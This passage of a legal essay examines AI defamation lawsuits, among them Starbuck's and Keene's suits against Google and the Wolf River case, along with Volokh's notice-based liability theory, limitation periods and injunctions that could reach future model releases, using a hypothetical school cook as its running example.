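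On July 24, 2026, Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. She acknowledged that the posts on X concerned Bard and that Starbuck was not suing over Bard's statements, but she refused to disregard the posts as evidence of what Google knew. Nobody had shown her a binding precedent that made them irrelevant, and because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, the two "may share a defamatory design". According to the opinion, Starbuck seeks damages only for the 22 answers that came after Bard's, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) suggests that the ruling could make Google liable for Bard's answers.

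The reasoning about Bard helps people in Tilsby's position, but the evidence for it is weak. A shared product name is little evidence that two products' weights have anything in common. The false claims also changed. Knowing that Bard wrongly linked a man to a white supremacist doesn't mean knowing that a later model will invent a criminal record for him.

Tilsby might have better evidence. If the company's model cards showed that it had built the autumn release on the spring release, she could argue that a complaint about the spring release also warned the company about the autumn one. If the company had trained the autumn release from scratch, she could argue that it had used the same archives again. And if both releases produced the false claim that she had taken £6,000 from the holiday fund, the company could hardly claim to be surprised by the second.

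The 2025 letters are probably stronger evidence for Starbuck than his posts, because they arrived just before the statements he is suing over. But neither side gave the court copies, so Adams did not know which claims the letters identified. She thought they might have covered the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted. Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers instead of its engineers, but Adams found no binding case that required Starbuck to write to the engineers, and she noted that managing an AI tool is a team effort.

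Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams let him rely on this allegation for now, but it deserves little weight because a model that can make up a criminal record could also have made up the admission.

None of these allegations has been proved. At this stage a Delaware court accepts a claimant's factual allegations as true and considers only whether he could conceivably win. Google also assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling doesn't settle that question. The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Google's internal records could show who read the complaints and whether anyone checked the newer models for the same problem.

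Starbuck and Google agreed to treat him as a public figure for the motion, so he has to prove actual malice. Tilsby would need to prove only negligence. Even if an old letter is poor evidence that an engineer knew what the autumn release would generate about her, it might be good evidence that a careful company would have checked.

### Claims that continued after an apology

James Keene's case against Google is a closer example of the same false claim appearing twice. Keene went to prison on a drug charge in the 1990s and earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against another prisoner. His memoir about it later became a television series.

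Keene alleges in his lawsuit that in May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murders he had nothing to do with. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not say this. Keene complained three times, and he alleges that Google apologized each time and blamed its AI. The model may have confused him with another prisoner, much as ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood had committed the crimes he had reported.

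On September 14, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let Keene proceed with his claims about three of the four overviews. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the decision at length. Google relied on its warning that AI Overviews may include mistakes, but searches by Keene's lawyer had shown no warning, and the judge left that dispute for later. He also rejected the argument that a link to an accurate page cures a false summary. He distinguished *Walters* because the journalist there had chosen to use a chatbot and had several reasons to doubt it, whereas someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts.

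Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He now alleges that the false statements continued until at least September 28, 2026. One of them, dated June 15, repeated the 2025 overviews' false claim that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro between those two dates, so a new model may have repeated an old falsehood. That would not show that the falsehood persisted from one model to the next, because AI Overviews summarize search results and both models could have misread the same page. This hardly matters for the lawsuit. Bot Mutiny reports that Keene has to prove actual malice because he counts as a public figure for this purpose. An apology is useful evidence that somebody at Google knew the claim was false. Google may answer that it corrected each error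 when he reported it and didn't know it would return. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

The claimants in the Minnesota case over Wolf River Electric, a solar company, may not have to prove knowledge. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's false claims that the company was being sued over its sales practices. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

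The case is formally *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), after the company's legal name. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that four of the company's officers are also suing because some of the overviews named them. They are closer to Tilsby's position than Starbuck or Keene are. But their company can count its cancelled contracts, while a school cook may never find out why a landlord turned her down. No court appears to have ruled on whether Google was negligent since the case returned to state court.

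### Volokh's case for liability after notice

Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2023), the most developed proposal for how courts should handle these complaints, argues that existing defamation law can already make AI companies liable. His *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how notice can establish knowledge or recklessness. When a company designs a model, it is very unlikely to know that the model will defame a particular person. Once that person writes in and shows that a quotation or a prosecution does not exist, somebody at the company knows the claim is false. The company could then add the false assertion to a table and check the model's answers against it before users see them. If it failed to do so fairly promptly, it would be publishing the claim knowing it was false, or at least recklessly.

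Volokh compares the company to a newspaper that receives recordings clearing the man it is about to accuse and doesn't listen to them. The Supreme Court treated that as evidence of actual malice in 1989. He also compares the company to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book once somebody has told the owner what is in it.

The proposal fits the problem of successive releases well, although Volokh doesn't discuss them there. The company learns from Tilsby's letter that the theft never happened, and this remains true whichever model generates the claim. Like a name filter, the table would also be easy to carry over to the autumn release, so a company would find it hard to excuse dropping it when launching a new model. But it would be difficult to prove that the people responsible for the new model knew about the letter. A company might even keep complaints away from its engineers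 for that reason, though a court could regard this as deliberately avoiding the truth.

Some complaints will be wrong or dishonest, so Volokh would not require the company to investigate when the subject disputes an allegation that the model accurately reported from a credible source. This is sensible, but it would have left Tilsby without help for the two months before the newspaper corrected its article. The rule would do more for someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, because the company could search for a source and find none.

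Volokh concedes that a filter might also block some harmless mentions of a person. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he worries more that negligence claims might lead companies to limit what their models say about any real person, even when it is accurate. A reporter can take extra care over a story about a private figure, but a model may not be able to tell private people from public officials, so its answers about officials could become vaguer too. Tilsby would benefit from vaguer answers, but the public would lose out if models became equally reluctant to discuss a mayor's conviction.

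A filter can also miss a paraphrase. Suppose the spring release falsely accuses Tilsby in 120 of every 1,000 answers about her, and the filter catches 95% of those. Six accusations still get through. Volokh would not hold the company liable for knowing defamation over those six, because he requires only reasonable steps. He also thinks a company whose model can pass a bar exam could probably check an answer for one person's name and one accusation. That was a fair point in 2023, and models have since become far better at such checks.

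A new release makes the problem harder because the accusation itself may change. If the autumn model falsely claims that the school dismissed Tilsby for fraud, her letter doesn't contain that claim in any wording. A filter for the holiday fund accusation would miss it, and the company could plausibly say that nobody had told it about this claim. A careful company would therefore check new releases for any accusation of dishonesty against her, and courts might come to expect that under the negligence standard.

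Volokh acknowledges that liability would require juries to judge technical evidence about what a filter can do, and that small companies might be unable to get insurance. John Goldberg, a Harvard expert on tort law, found most of the analysis persuasive but the prospects "in some ways less grim", according to Volokh in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. These concerns are a better argument against liability for every careless design than against liability for ignoring a specific letter, since even a small company can read the letters it receives.

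### Whether a new release restarts the clock

A claimant has to sue within a limited time, usually between one and three years in American states and one year in England. Under the single publication rule, all copies of one edition of a newspaper count as a single publication, and the time limit runs from when the edition first appears. Without the rule, a publisher could face a new lawsuit whenever somebody found an old copy in a library. American courts generally apply the same rule to web pages that stay online unchanged. But reissuing a hardback as a paperback usually counts as a new publication, and the time limit starts again.

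No court appears to have decided how the rule applies to successive AI models. A model composes each answer when somebody asks for it, so its answers resemble credit reports, which an agency sends out separately on request. A federal appeals court held in 1988 that each report had its own time limit. A company might argue that its chatbot is more like a web page that it keeps online, and that updating the model doesn't make the accusation new, but this is not very convincing given how the answers are produced. If a judge instead compared a release to an edition, the next release would look like a new edition.

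Suppose a landlord receives the false answer about Tilsby from the spring release in April 2026, and an employer receives it from the autumn release in October. With a one-year limit, Tilsby has until April 2027 to sue over the landlord's answer. If the employer's answer is a separate publication, she has until October 2027 to sue over it, but she would also have to prove separately that this answer reached somebody and harmed her. This puts her at a disadvantage compared with someone suing a newspaper, where one claim covers every copy.

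In some American states, the time limit for suing over a hidden defamatory statement starts only when the person it concerns could reasonably have discovered it. This could be important for AI answers that only a stranger sees.

The law is less certain in England. Section 8 of the Defamation Act 2013 keeps the original starting date for the limitation period when the same publisher repeats substantially the same statement, unless the manner of publication is materially different. A company could argue that the October answer repeats the April one. However, the section applies only if the first publication was to the public, and an answer to a single landlord may not qualify. An AI Overview that appears for everybody who searches her name is more likely to qualify. Judges can also allow extra time to sue.

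Old statements can be useful even when it is too late to sue over them. In a state with a one-year limit, the deadline to sue over what Bard produced in 2023 would have passed by October 2025, but Starbuck could still use his complaints about Bard as evidence of what Google knew. Tilsby should therefore keep her letters and screenshots even after the model that produced the answers has been retired.

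### Orders that cover models not yet trained

Tilsby would probably prefer an injunction, a court order forbidding the company to repeat the accusation, over a small sum of money. An injunction binds a company and the people who act for it, so it can apply to models not yet trained if, like the Munich order against Google, it names no particular model.

American judges are more reluctant to forbid speech in advance and very rarely do so before a trial. Many are willing, though, to stop a defendant repeating a specific statement after a court has found it false and defamatory. California's highest court approved such orders in principle in 2007. The Munich court did not consider AI Overviews protected as free speech, according to the magazine Security Management. Writing about American law on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh argues by contrast that a model's output deserves as much constitutional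 protection as the New York Times, mainly because readers have an interest in receiving it. An American court is therefore unlikely to issue an order like the Munich one before a full trial.

An order would also be difficult to word. "The company must not state that Maureen Tilsby stole from the staff holiday fund" is clear, but it doesn't cover a later invention about fraud. An order against any damaging statement about her would be too broad for most American courts, and could forbid accurate statements. Even with the narrower order, no developer can guarantee that a model will never produce the banned sentence, because it chooses its words partly at random. An order to test each new release before launch, like the one a regulator could make, would be more practical, but no American court appears to have made one against an AI company.

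### Why few private people sue

In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (Reason, 2026), Volokh counts nine AI defamation lawsuits filed in American courts by June 2026. More than a billion people use these systems, so nine is very few even if false accusations are rare.

Expense must be a large part of the explanation. Disputes about negligence and actual malice often require costly discovery, and the Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that even a successful defence can be a financial burden. Google can afford to defend a case much more easily than a school cook can afford to bring one. Starbuck waited nine months for a decision that only allowed his case to continue. Keene first complained in May 2025 and was still amending his lawsuit 17 months later.

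American lawyers often work for a share of the damages, so they look for clients with large, provable losses. Wolf River can point to contracts that customers cancelled, while Tilsby may have only one rejected application for a flat. In England, the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs, which is frightening for someone who isn't sure how many people saw the answer. She might do better to sue a tenant-screening service that copied the answer into a report, because courts have long experience with people who repeat false statements, but this wouldn't change the model.

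A claimant may also have to sue more than once. Sergii Grybniak filed both the eighth and ninth lawsuits on Volokh's list. A court had found that he sold crypto tokens without the required registration, but no court had found that he committed fraud. He alleges that Google's Gemini and X.AI's Grok both wrongly reported a finding of fraud and continued to do so after he told the companies about the error. Each company trained its own model, so he sued them separately.

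Six months before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta because a Meta chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the January 6 riot. He later dropped the Meta case, Claims Journal reports. The same false claim is among the statements he attributes to Google's AI in August 2025, and changes to Meta's chatbot could not have removed it from Google's.

If a company offers Tilsby a settlement, she should ask for promises that cover its future models and their training data. Other companies could still keep training on the Harnsey article. And if the settling company has published its weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, the settlement won't change the copies that other businesses already hold.
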